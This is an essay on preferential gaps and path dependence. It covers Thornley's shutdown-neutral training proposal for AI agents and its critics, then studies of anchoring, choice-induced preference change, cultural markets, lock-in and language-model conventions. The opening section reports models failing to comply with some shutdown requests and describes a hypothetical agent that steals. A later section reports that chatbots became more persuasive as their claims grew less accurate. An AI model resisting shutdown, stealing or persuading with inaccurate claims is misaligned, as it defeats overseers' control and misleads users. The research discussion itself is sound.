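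An agent that chooses at random between two options could have a preferential gap between them or be indifferent. Thornley therefore adds the sweetening test, and counts the agent as indifferent only if every improvement or worsening of either option would settle its choice.

The difference affects how developers would train the agent. Suppose they want a dollar to count equally in one-step and two-step histories. One gamble gives an even chance of a one-step history that earns a dollar and a two-step history that earns nothing. A second gamble puts the dollar in the two-step history instead. Developers would first train the agent to choose between these gambles at random. They would then make it indifferent between them by training it to choose the first gamble whenever its one-dollar prize is raised to two dollars.

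The trained agents appear to have preference gaps between histories of different lengths. In an earlier experiment by Cullen and colleagues with a smaller Llama model, the coin in the longer history was always worth more, by between 1 and 25 units. The model chose the longer history in 436 of 1,000 prompts. Its average neutrality was 0.97, so its odds of choosing either history must have been close to even on most prompts, whatever the margin. If it had been indifferent at a margin of 1, it should have chosen the longer history every time at a margin of 25.

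Indifference could also explain this behaviour. DReST divides each coin's value by the most the agent could collect in a history of that length, so the best short history and the best long one earn the same before the multiplier applies. An agent that valued only its share of what was available would be indifferent between them in every environment, and would randomise in the same way. Its ranking of two histories would depend on which others were available, which violates menu independence. Choices between definite histories cannot distinguish this agent from one with preferential gaps.

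### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's main objection to the proposal is that longer histories are often better. In one of his gridworlds, a history lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects both coins in the maze. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, yet both agents count as maximally useful. If the designers added more coins that could be reached only in a five-step history, the neutral agent would still choose at random and so miss more coins.

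If the short history were worth 1 and the long one 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 each time and the neutral agent 50.5 on average. With two possible lengths, the neutral agent collects at least half the maximum on average, but with ten it might collect little more than a tenth. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary idea. They chose it because an agent that maximised the average number of coins would have to prefer longer histories, and might then resist shutdown.

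Thornley's 2025 paper already contained a partial answer. Outside training, the agent does not choose between histories of definite length, so it does not pick a short one at random. It can also invest. Suppose it can earn its user a dollar now, or nothing now and three dollars at the next step if it is still running. Taking the dollar scores 1 whether or not the agent is shut down before the next step, for a total of 2. Waiting scores 0 if it is shut down and 3 if it is not, for a total of 3, so the agent waits.

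Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. His mistake is ignoring that refusing makes jail more likely. Thornley considers a similar case, in which a driver refuses to pay a man who offers to "protect" her car. Her reasoning fails because she would rather pay and keep her windscreen than save the money and lose the windscreen. A POST agent does not make this mistake, because it does not prefer a long history to a short one.

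This defends the agent's reasoning, but its user may well prefer the long history. Thornley gives an example where the user could lose a lot. An agent can earn its user one dollar by working or two by stealing. It earns another 100 dollars if it is still running at the next step, but stealing almost certainly leads to early shutdown.

| | Work | Steal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 1% | 99% |
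| Dollars if it shuts down early | 1 | 2 |
| Dollars if it keeps running | 101 | 102 |
| Average earnings | $100 | $3 |

The agent steals because theft earns it a dollar more, however long it runs before shutdown. Thornley points out that it will at least let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to dislike stealing. This is a reasonable answer for harms that people notice and can undo. It is weaker for a mistake that does lasting damage before anyone reacts. People may also have to retrain the agent to avoid one kind of recklessness after another.

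Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the evidence for widespread resistance is limited. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted seven current models during software tasks and found that the models failed to comply with 0.8 to 3.6 percent of shutdown requests, depending on the set of tasks. Rates this low would not justify making today's models as reckless as the agent in the example, but Thornley's proposal is a precaution for agents far more capable of resisting.

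## Experiments on how choices and other people shape preferences

Thornley's training method rewards an agent for continuing to choose at random wherever it lacks a preference. People, by contrast, often let an arbitrary first choice guide their later ones. It is hard to tell whether this changes their preferences. Someone who likes what she chose may have liked it all along, or her answers may have changed while her preferences stayed the same. If her preferences did change, the change may have filled a gap in them or overturned a settled preference.

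### Arbitrary first prices

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. A random draw decided which answer counted, and each student could end up buying one of the products.

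Students with high numbers offered far more than those with low numbers, even though the digits should have been irrelevant. The table shows average offers from the fifths of the class with the lowest, middle and highest numbers.

| Product | Lowest fifth | Middle fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $13.45 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $29.27 | $55.64 |
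| Average wine | $8.64 | $12.55 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $18.09 | $37.55 |

Yet over 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that a student starts with a range of acceptable prices, say 5 to 30 dollars for the average wine and 10 to 50 for the rare one. If her digits are 25, the price falls within both ranges, so they don't determine whether she should buy either bottle. If she happens to say yes to the average bottle, then to be consistent she must also say yes to the rare one, and any maximum she later names for either must be at least 25 dollars. Her later answers will look as if she had known all along what the wine was worth to her.

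Students might have taken the digits as a hint about market prices, so the later experiments used an unpleasant noise over headphones, which has no market price. Participants heard a sample, said whether they would listen again for a certain sum (the anchor), and then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of various lengths. Among 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who first considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who first considered 10 cents. This difference did not shrink over nine rounds, although everyone asked for more to hear longer noises.

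Two variations show how much the first answer matters. In one, 90 students priced noises ten times as long. Those who began with the shortest asked for $3.78 to hear it and worked up to $7.15 for the longest, while those who began with the longest asked for $5.16 and worked down to $2.01 for the shortest. In the other, 44 students considered 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order, each with a different noise. By the third noise everyone had seen the same three sums, but those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who had started at 90 asked for 63. The order should not have mattered if they had treated the sums as information.

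Bidding against other people did not correct the first answers either. Groups of six to eight students competed for the chance to be paid for listening to noises. The bids within each group drew closer together, but around a level that depended on the group's anchor. Payments averaged 59 cents per noise in groups that had first considered a dollar, and 8 cents in groups that had first considered 10 cents.

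These results fit the idea that people's preferences between money and noise have a gap, which they fill with whatever is at hand. The 90 students also ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus, and their anchors didn't affect its rank. Apparently the anchors changed the price students put on the noise without changing how annoying they found it. But anchors also shift people's estimates of facts. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a number from a wheel of fortune influenced guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations. A student who had an exact value for the keyboard but could not retrieve it might be pulled towards her digits in the same way. This explanation is less plausible for the cases in Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, where some people who had sampled an experience seemed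 to have no prior sense of whether it was good or bad.

The size of the effect is in dispute. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for 29 percent more than those who had considered 10 cents, compared with 50 percent more in the original. The standardised effect (the difference divided by the spread of the answers) was 0.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.71, compared with about 0.94 in the original. The 29 percent figure depends on counting every demand above 100 cents as 101 cents, as in the original experiment. Without that adjustment, the two averages were almost identical.

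*Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a 2013 post by Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson on their blog Data Colada, argues that the replication was too imprecise to count as a failure. Nearly half of the Italian answers were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to pull them down. Simonsohn also repeats the social security experiment with a new class every year and reports that it works, although those students answer hypothetically.

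Pooled estimates help explain the disagreement. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results on judgements of all kinds and finds a large average effect of 0.83. But the effect seems to be smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number and when people have money at stake, and the social security experiment had both features. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, combined earlier studies of what people would pay with new replications and found the effect generally robust. Anchors probably do influence what people will pay, but they are unlikely to triple the amount someone would pay for a keyboard.

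### Liking what one has chosen

If the graduate takes the orchestral job, she may come to like music more and law less. The psychologist Jack Brehm tested this idea in 1956 with an experiment now called the free-choice experiment. Participants rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically they rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this spreading, and for decades they took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance. People feel discomfort at having turned down something with attractive features, and they relieve it by coming to like the rejected item less.

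Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that spreading would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose half the participants like poster X at 8 out of 10 and poster Y at 6, and the other half the reverse. Because ratings are imprecise, everyone happens to rate both posters 7 the first time. Each person then chooses the poster she really prefers, and the second time she accurately rates it 8 and the other 6.

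| | True liking (X, Y) | First ratings | Choice | Second ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the participants | 8, 6 | 7, 7 | X | 8, 6 |
| The other half | 6, 8 | 7, 7 | Y | 6, 8 |

In both halves, the chosen poster's rating rises by a point and the rejected poster's falls by a point, a spread of 2, even though nobody's true liking changes. The choice only reveals which of the first ratings were too low. A control group that never chose would not expose the problem, because an experimenter who didn't know who preferred which poster would average over both halves, and each poster's average rating would stay at 7.

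The same mistake affected an experiment by Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom, in which four-year-olds chose between two stickers they had rated equally, and then between the rejected one and a third. They took the rejected sticker only 37 percent of the time, which looked like evidence that they had come to like it less. Chen and Risen explain the result with the example of a child who picks an apple over a banana and is then offered the banana or a cherry. Her ranking of the three must be apple, banana, cherry; apple, cherry, banana; or cherry, apple, banana. The cherry beats the banana in two of these, so if the rankings are equally likely, she should take the banana only a third of the time, even if her preferences haven't changed.

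Comparing hard choices with easy ones does not solve the problem either. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated participants whose preferences never changed. The simulated ratings spread apart after choices between similarly rated items and hardly at all after easy choices, the pattern dissonance theory predicts. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that Chen and Risen's general theorem is incorrect as stated, although part of it can be saved. But the bias arises in simulations under ordinary assumptions, so the old results remain unreliable.

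One remedy is to let the control group choose too, but only after the second rating, so that choosing cannot have caused any spreading in that group. Chen and Risen had University of Chicago students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. The spread is the number of places the chosen print rose plus the number the rejected one fell.

| | Participants | Spread if they chose before re-ranking | Spread if they chose afterwards |
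|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 80 | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment, in which they were sure to receive the chosen print | 100 | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the first experiment, the difference between the groups could easily have arisen by chance. In the second, choosing may have caused about half of the spread, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

This control could hide the process that matters for gaps. Someone who cannot rank two prints still has to put them in some order. If she orders them arbitrarily the second time and then makes a choice that matches that order, she will show as much spreading as someone who had a preference from the start. Chen and Risen found that students in both groups contradicted their first ranking about equally often, and took this as a sign that re-ranking had not affected the choice. Their finding is some evidence against such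 an effect, but it does not rule it out.

Later studies with improved designs mostly find a modest effect. Izuma and Murayama's review puts the average at 0.26 standard deviations. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, a more recent meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman of studies free of the artefact, also finds that choices change preferences. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments on 189 infants who could not yet speak, and the results suggest that the effect does not depend on talking oneself into a decision. However, *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports no change in an experiment that asked people to compare the items directly.

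Most of this work relies on hypothetical choices or on ratings with nothing at stake. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) tested whether the effect survives when people choose between gambles for real money. Each participant first chose between a target gamble and one that was plainly worse or better, for example with a top prize 20 pence lower or higher. This let the experimenters decide at random, without deception, who would choose the target and who would reject it. Everyone then chose between the target and a new gamble that was not plainly better or worse.

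The analysis was specified in advance and covered 586 people, after excluding anyone who had taken a plainly worse gamble. Over eight such pairs, people who had earlier chosen the targets took them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for people who had rejected them. Even in the four pairs that divided participants most evenly, where a difference was most likely to appear, the two groups differed by at most three percentage points.

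This is strong evidence that merely taking something does not make it more attractive. It is weaker evidence about the graduate, because turning down a plainly worse gamble is not a hard choice. If she comes to like music more, it may be because she had to decide what mattered to her. Alós-Ferrer and Granic set aside choices that involve such trade-offs, and regard the effect of those choices on economic preferences as an open question. The free-choice experiments do involve trade-offs, but like other forced choices, they cannot show whether the participants had gaps in their preferences.

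### Choices that people never made

Experimenters can also separate a choice from the preference behind it by misleading people about what they chose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made. This failure is called choice blindness.

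In later experiments of this kind, people who had accepted a swap became more likely to pick the originally rejected face when they saw the pair again. Chen and Risen's artefact cannot explain this, because the participants had first chosen the other face. However, people with a firm preference are presumably more likely to notice a swap, so those who accept one may mostly have had only a slight preference or none.

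Political attitudes are a harder test, because they should be firmer than other preferences. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people stated their views on political issues, and the researchers secretly moved some of the answers to the opposite side. Participants corrected only about half of these changes. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their views had shifted towards the false answers, considerably more so if they had also given arguments for the view they supposedly held. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

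A participant who accepted the opposite of her own answer, and readily argued for it, may never have had much of a view, even though she had already taken a side. If so, she had no settled preference to change. The effect of giving arguments fits this interpretation. If there are good considerations on both sides and she has not weighed them against each other, she can find reasons for either answer, and the reasons she has just given may then stay with her. The participants who made corrections, and so resisted the manipulation, are the clearest cases of a settled preference.

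### Songs in parallel worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how far other people's choices determine what becomes popular. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so any large differences between the worlds had to come from chance and from visitors' influence on one another.

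Download counts made success more unequal. Popular songs were more popular than among visitors who chose independently, and unpopular songs were less popular. Success also became harder to predict, because different songs did well in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. A song called "Lockdown" ranked 26th among independent visitors, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the songs that independent visitors liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well. Early luck had the most influence on the many songs in between.

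In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) let the songs build up real download counts and then inverted the ranking in some worlds, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity partly became real. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, and visitors to the inverted worlds downloaded fewer songs overall. This drop suggests that the counts alone did not determine what people liked, since visitors would otherwise have been just as happy with the songs at the top of the inverted list.

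A reanalysis of the original data casts doubt on whether tastes changed at all. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it afterwards. Download counts affected which songs people tried, but had no material effect on whether people downloaded a song after hearing it. Suppose visitors like two songs equally well, and one in five people who hear each song downloads it. If 500 people try the first and 100 try the second, the first gets 100 downloads and the second gets 20.

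Music Lab is therefore better evidence about attention than about gaps in preferences. A visitor who has not heard a song lacks information about it, and the download counts help her decide what to listen to. Similarly, if all the graduate's friends become lawyers, she may visit law firms but never sit in on a rehearsal, and then choose law without having compared the two careers on equal terms. Nobody used Music Lab for long enough to show how long such differences last, so answering that question requires models and historical records.

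### Conversations with AI systems

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much conversations with chatbots shift political opinions, in three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues. The researchers used control groups to measure how much people's answers changed without persuasion.

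Talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a short message written by the same model, depending on the model. A month later, participants still showed between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o, so the shift was too durable to be only politeness towards the chatbot.

The most persuasive models generally packed their replies with factual claims. This suggests that many participants changed their views because they thought they had learned something, as the graduate would after an audition. If so, the chatbot changed opinions by changing beliefs about the facts, which it could do even if participants' preferences had no gaps. Those new beliefs may have been false, since the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Testing whether an AI system can fill a real gap would require participants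 who already know the relevant facts and still cannot rank the options.

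## Path dependence and lock-in in models and in history

Chance can determine what a whole population does if each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. Economists call an outcome path-dependent when it depends on the order of early events, including accidental ones, and locked in when it becomes hard or impossible to leave. Lock-in need not be bad, since a population can settle on the best option as easily as on a poor one.

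### An urn and a market

The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple model of this. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The first four draws might go like this.

| Draw | Chance of red | Ball drawn | Urn afterwards | Share of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Red | 2 red, 1 blue | 67% |
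| 2 | 2/3 | Red | 3 red, 1 blue | 75% |
| 3 | 3/4 | Blue | 3 red, 2 blue | 60% |
| 4 | 3/5 | Red | 4 red, 2 blue | 67% |

This sequence has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. The other three orders of three reds and one blue have the same probability, so the chance of three reds in four draws is 4/20, or 1/5. The chances of zero, one, two and four reds are also 1/5 each. After any number of draws, every possible number of reds is equally likely, so the long-run share of red is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

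In any one run, however, the share settles down. Once the urn holds 100 balls, the next draw moves the share by less than one percentage point. The early draws therefore matter most. If the first three are all red, the long-run share of red will be 80 percent on average, and blue has only a 1 in 16 chance of ending up in the majority. Chance has the most influence on a population with little history. An urn that began with 100 balls of each colour would almost certainly stay between 40 and 60 percent red.

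In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) presents a model in which one option takes over completely, whereas the urn normally keeps both colours. Buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose the technologies are worth the following to them.

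| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who favour A | 10 + number of A users | 7 + number of B users |
| Buyers who favour B | 7 + number of A users | 10 + number of B users |

At first everyone chooses their favourite, and the lead moves back and forth at random. But if A gets four users ahead, even a buyer who favours B gets one unit more from A, so everyone chooses A from then on. One technology is certain to get four ahead eventually, and with these numbers it takes 16 buyers on average. Lock-in also becomes harder to reverse over time. When A is four users ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 would persuade a buyer who favours B to choose B. When A is 100 ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 97.

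The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose everyone values A at 10 plus 1 for each earlier user, and B at 4 plus 3 for each earlier user. The first buyer takes A, and so does everyone else. The 21st buyer gets 30 from A, but would have got 64 from B if the first 20 had chosen B. This happens because early buyers ignore how their choices affect later ones, and it doesn't depend on chance.

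Every buyer in Arthur's market has a preference, and their tastes stay fixed, but buyers with preferential gaps could produce the same history. Suppose all buyers are alike, cannot rank A and B while neither is more than three users ahead, and choose by coin toss until one is. The lead follows the same random path, and the market tips at the same point. We therefore can't tell from sales records alone whether chance overrode the tastes of half the buyers or decided between technologies that none of them could initially rank. In the first case, half the buyers would have been better off if the other technology had won, while in the second, nobody would have had a reason at the start to prefer that outcome.

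### Information cascades

People may also copy one another because they think others know something they don't. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can lead a whole population to the wrong choice even when everyone reasons correctly.

In a hypothetical example, musicians decide one at a time whether to join a new orchestra, which is equally likely to thrive or fail. Joining costs 1/2, and membership is worth 1 if the orchestra thrives and 0 if it fails. Each musician has a private tip that is right 70 percent of the time. She can see earlier musicians' decisions but not their tips.

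1. The first musician joins if her tip is good.
2. The second can work out the first one's tip from her decision. If her own tip agrees, she does the same. If it conflicts, the two tips cancel out and she tosses a coin.
3. Suppose both join and the third musician has a bad tip. The first must have had a good tip, and the second probably did. Even counting her own tip, the third puts the chance of success at about 57 percent, so she joins.
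4. The fourth learns nothing from this, because the third would have joined whatever her tip was. The fourth is therefore in the same position and also joins, as does everyone after her.

From the third musician onwards, the queue is in a cascade: everyone makes the same choice, whatever their private information. If the first two had made opposite choices, the third would have been in the same position as the first.

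When the orchestra is going to thrive, the first two decisions start a correct cascade 59.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 19.5 percent of the time. In the long run, musicians in the queue choose correctly about 75 percent of the time, hardly better than the 70 percent a single musician would achieve by following her own tip. Pooling hundreds of tips would almost certainly give the right answer.

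Cascades are also fragile, because a thousand people joining provide no more evidence than the first two. If a newspaper publishes a bad tip that is as reliable as the private ones, the next musician with a bad tip of her own will stay away, and the cascade breaks. In Arthur's market, by contrast, a long run of adoptions makes the outcome more secure. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that this fragility explains why mass behaviour sometimes changes suddenly, which theories based on punishment or a taste for conformity do not easily explain.

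The musicians all want the same thing and disagree only about a fact, so a cascade settles what people do without filling any gap in their preferences. Download counts in the Music Lab experiment similarly influenced which songs people tried.

### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known historical test of these ideas is the typewriter keyboard. In 1985, the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout, which Remington began selling in the 1870s, had won largely by accident. It was designed partly to stop the typebars of early machines from jamming. Typists learned it because offices had those machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. Later designs no longer jammed, but by then nobody had much reason to switch alone. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten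 days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in their 1990 article "The Fable of the Keys". They found that the Navy had compared its groups of typists badly, and that Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, had probably been involved in the study. In a 1956 experiment for the US government, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than typists who got the same amount of extra practice on QWERTY. Most ergonomic studies found that Dvorak's advantage was a few percent. Liebowitz and Margolis also noted that QWERTY had beaten many rivals in the early market, some of them in public typing contests.

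Their criticism undermines most of the evidence that QWERTY is a costly mistake. IIASA, the research institute near Vienna where Arthur worked on his model, nevertheless uses the keyboard as an example of an inferior design that won. QWERTY's success could be path-dependent even if the layout isn't inferior. If several layouts are about equally good, an early lead could easily have decided between them, and typists lost little. Railway gauges show more clearly why early choices last. According to the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, a railway benefits more from a gauge when more connecting lines use it, so the first lines in a region can determine the gauge of later ones even if another width would have served as well.

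### Attitudes in East Germany

A typist can use QWERTY without preferring it, so lock-in of behavior doesn't show that history shapes what people want. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, tested whether it does by comparing East and West Germans, who had lived under different political systems between 1945 and 1990. Surveys in 1997 and 2002 asked whether the state or private bodies should provide financial security in five situations, such as unemployment, sickness and old age. East Germans were more likely to choose the state, even after the researchers allowed for income, employment and other circumstances. The difference was largest among older people, who had spent longer under communism if they came from the East.

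The two populations were growing more alike. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the difference would almost disappear within 20 to 40 years if the trend stayed linear. They attributed about a third of the change to younger generations replacing older ones, and the rest to individuals changing their minds.

*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) added a survey from 2017 and found that the convergence between East and West Germans had slowed after 2002. In 1997, people from the East had been 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to favour the state, depending on the question. These differences shrank by 4 to 7 points by 2002, but most of them hardly moved over the next 15 years. The difference on support for the sick fell by only 1.5 points, to 9.8, and at that rate it would take another 98 years to close. People who answered all three surveys showed no significant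 convergence after 2002, so most of the later convergence came from new generations. West Germans had also become more favourable to the state, so the two sides did not simply converge on the old western view.

Even among Germans born in the 1990s, those with a parent from the East were more likely to favour the state on all five questions, though the difference was statistically significant on only two. Being born in the East made no clear difference by itself. Families may therefore pass on an attitude after the system that produced it has gone.

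Some of the original difference probably predates communism. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, show that in 1924 left-wing parties already won 40.6 percent of the vote in the future East, compared with 25.4 percent in the future West. About a fifth of the East's population moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked communism probably had more reason to go. Becker and colleagues find the evidence from convergence and from years spent under communism more convincing than the simple comparison of East and West, and conclude that communism had some lasting effect.

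The surveys cannot show whether communism filled gaps in people's preferences or reversed preferences they would otherwise have had. They also cannot fully separate preferences from beliefs. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that people from the East were more likely to think social conditions determine a person's success, and someone who believes this has a reason to want state support whatever her values. The German records do show that political attitudes can outlast their cause by decades and still fade, which is strong path dependence but not permanent lock-in.

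### How conventions form and fall

Experimenters can watch a group settle on a convention within an hour and then try to dislodge it. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random, showed both the same face and asked them to name it. They earned money if their names matched and lost some if they did not. Nobody knew how large the group was or had any incentive to reach group-wide agreement, yet every group soon agreed on one name.

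The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, the convention survived, and by the end an average of only 6 percent of the other members used the new name. In the five groups with 25 to 31 percent, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to overturn the convention.

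The threshold is rough because the experiment had only ten groups, and Centola and colleagues stress that it would differ in other settings. In their model, for example, people who remember more past rounds are harder to shift. Participants also had no attachment to the name they were using, since their goal was to match their partners and any name would do. The experiment shows how a committed minority can overturn an arbitrary convention, but people may resist much longer when they have come to care about the convention.

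Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had copies of four language models from 2023 and 2024 play a similar game. In each round, two of 24 copies each had to pick a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 otherwise. Each copy could see only its own last five rounds. Each population settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds per copy for three of the four models.

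Some letters won far more often than others. Pure chance would have made each letter win equally often, as each colour does in Pólya's urn. The imbalance appeared even where individual copies showed no bias at first. Offered only Q and M, a copy of Llama 3.1 with no memory of earlier rounds chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. A bias appeared after two failures in a row. A copy that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose M 55 percent of the time. With the letters in that history swapped, an unbiased copy would have chosen Q 55 percent of the time, but the copy chose M 85 percent of the time. Small asymmetries like this add up as copies meet one another, and most populations ended up with M.

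The same asymmetry affected how easily a minority could overturn a convention. For one model, about 2 percent of the population, or a single copy in a population of 48, was enough to replace the weaker letter. For another, replacing the stronger letter took 67 percent. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed minority. An outcome can therefore look like an accident of history when it mostly reflects a hidden tendency. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers need to test groups of models as well as single ones.

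### Feedback between people and language models

Chatbots learn from what people write, and people learn from chatbots. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench false beliefs and reduce the diversity of people's values. They support the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and data on real chatbot use. These three kinds of evidence differ a good deal in strength.

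In the mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements and from what a chatbot tells them. The chatbot bases its answer on what those same people believe. Each person treats the answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats her own opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the chatbot. With N − 1 people and one chatbot, the group becomes certain of something false if

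(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the left side is 0.81 and the group finds the truth. With both weights at 0.11, the left side is 1.21, and early errors grow until new measurements can no longer correct them. The result depends on people never noticing the double counting. It also leaves out fact-checking and anything the chatbot learns from other sources. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that both would pull the group back towards the truth.

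The simulation replaced the people with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each had an opinion on a political or social question and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy whose only information was the group's opinions. On all four questions, opinions became much less varied and gathered near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language as well as in equations. The simulation is poor evidence about people, because no people took part and the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority.

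The usage data came from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, mainly concepts about morality, politics or religion. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When a new version of a model replaced an old one, the trend in variety turned downwards in all three cases they could test. They also followed the most active users individually and found a decline after updates on all six measures, though it was statistically significant on only two.

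These declines fit the hypothesis, but something else that changed at the same dates could have caused them, and Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. The range of concepts could also narrow without people's values narrowing, for example if people raise fewer moral topics with a chatbot because they have started using it for work. The data contain no evidence that anyone's values became hard to change, which is what lock-in would mean.

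### Whether the origin of a preference matters

Suppose the graduate comes to prefer music because an orchestra happened to advertise in the week she finished her degree. She may wonder whether a preference with such a history should count for anything. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster raised this doubt about what he called adaptive preferences, which adjust to what a person can get, through a process she neither controls nor notices. The fox in the fable, for example, decides that the grapes are sour after finding he cannot reach them.

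Elster was criticizing the form of utilitarianism that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If people stop wanting what they cannot have, a society could do well by this standard while offering them very little. Elster did not object to people deliberately training themselves to enjoy what is available, or to their preferences changing as they learn from experience. One way to distinguish such changes from sour grapes is to change the options. The fox should want the grapes again once he has a ladder, whereas someone who has lived in both town and country, and learned that she likes the town, will probably still like it when a cottage comes up for sale. By this test, the East German attitudes do not look much like sour grapes, since they lasted for decades after alternatives became available.

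Defenders of adaptive preferences reply that a preference can be rational whatever caused it. Decision theorists ask whether a person's preferences fit together, not where they came from, and nearly everyone's tastes depend partly on upbringing and luck. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that adaptive preferences are often worth pursuing, and that what matters is whether the person endorses them on reflection. But the process that shaped the preference may also have shaped the endorsement. Someone who has adapted to poverty, for example, may sincerely approve of her modest wants. Her endorsement means more if she knows how those wants arose and has had a real chance to try something else.

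The defence works better when a new preference fills a gap than when it reverses an old one. The fox wanted the grapes, so his new opinion conflicts with his old one and hides a loss. The graduate ranked neither career above the other, so she can come to prefer music without contradicting anything she wanted before. She can't claim that preference as her own as she could if she had committed herself to music, but the fact that it began by chance is no reason to give it up. She also has no reason to think that the lawyers in her class chose badly, since a different advertisement might have made her one of them.

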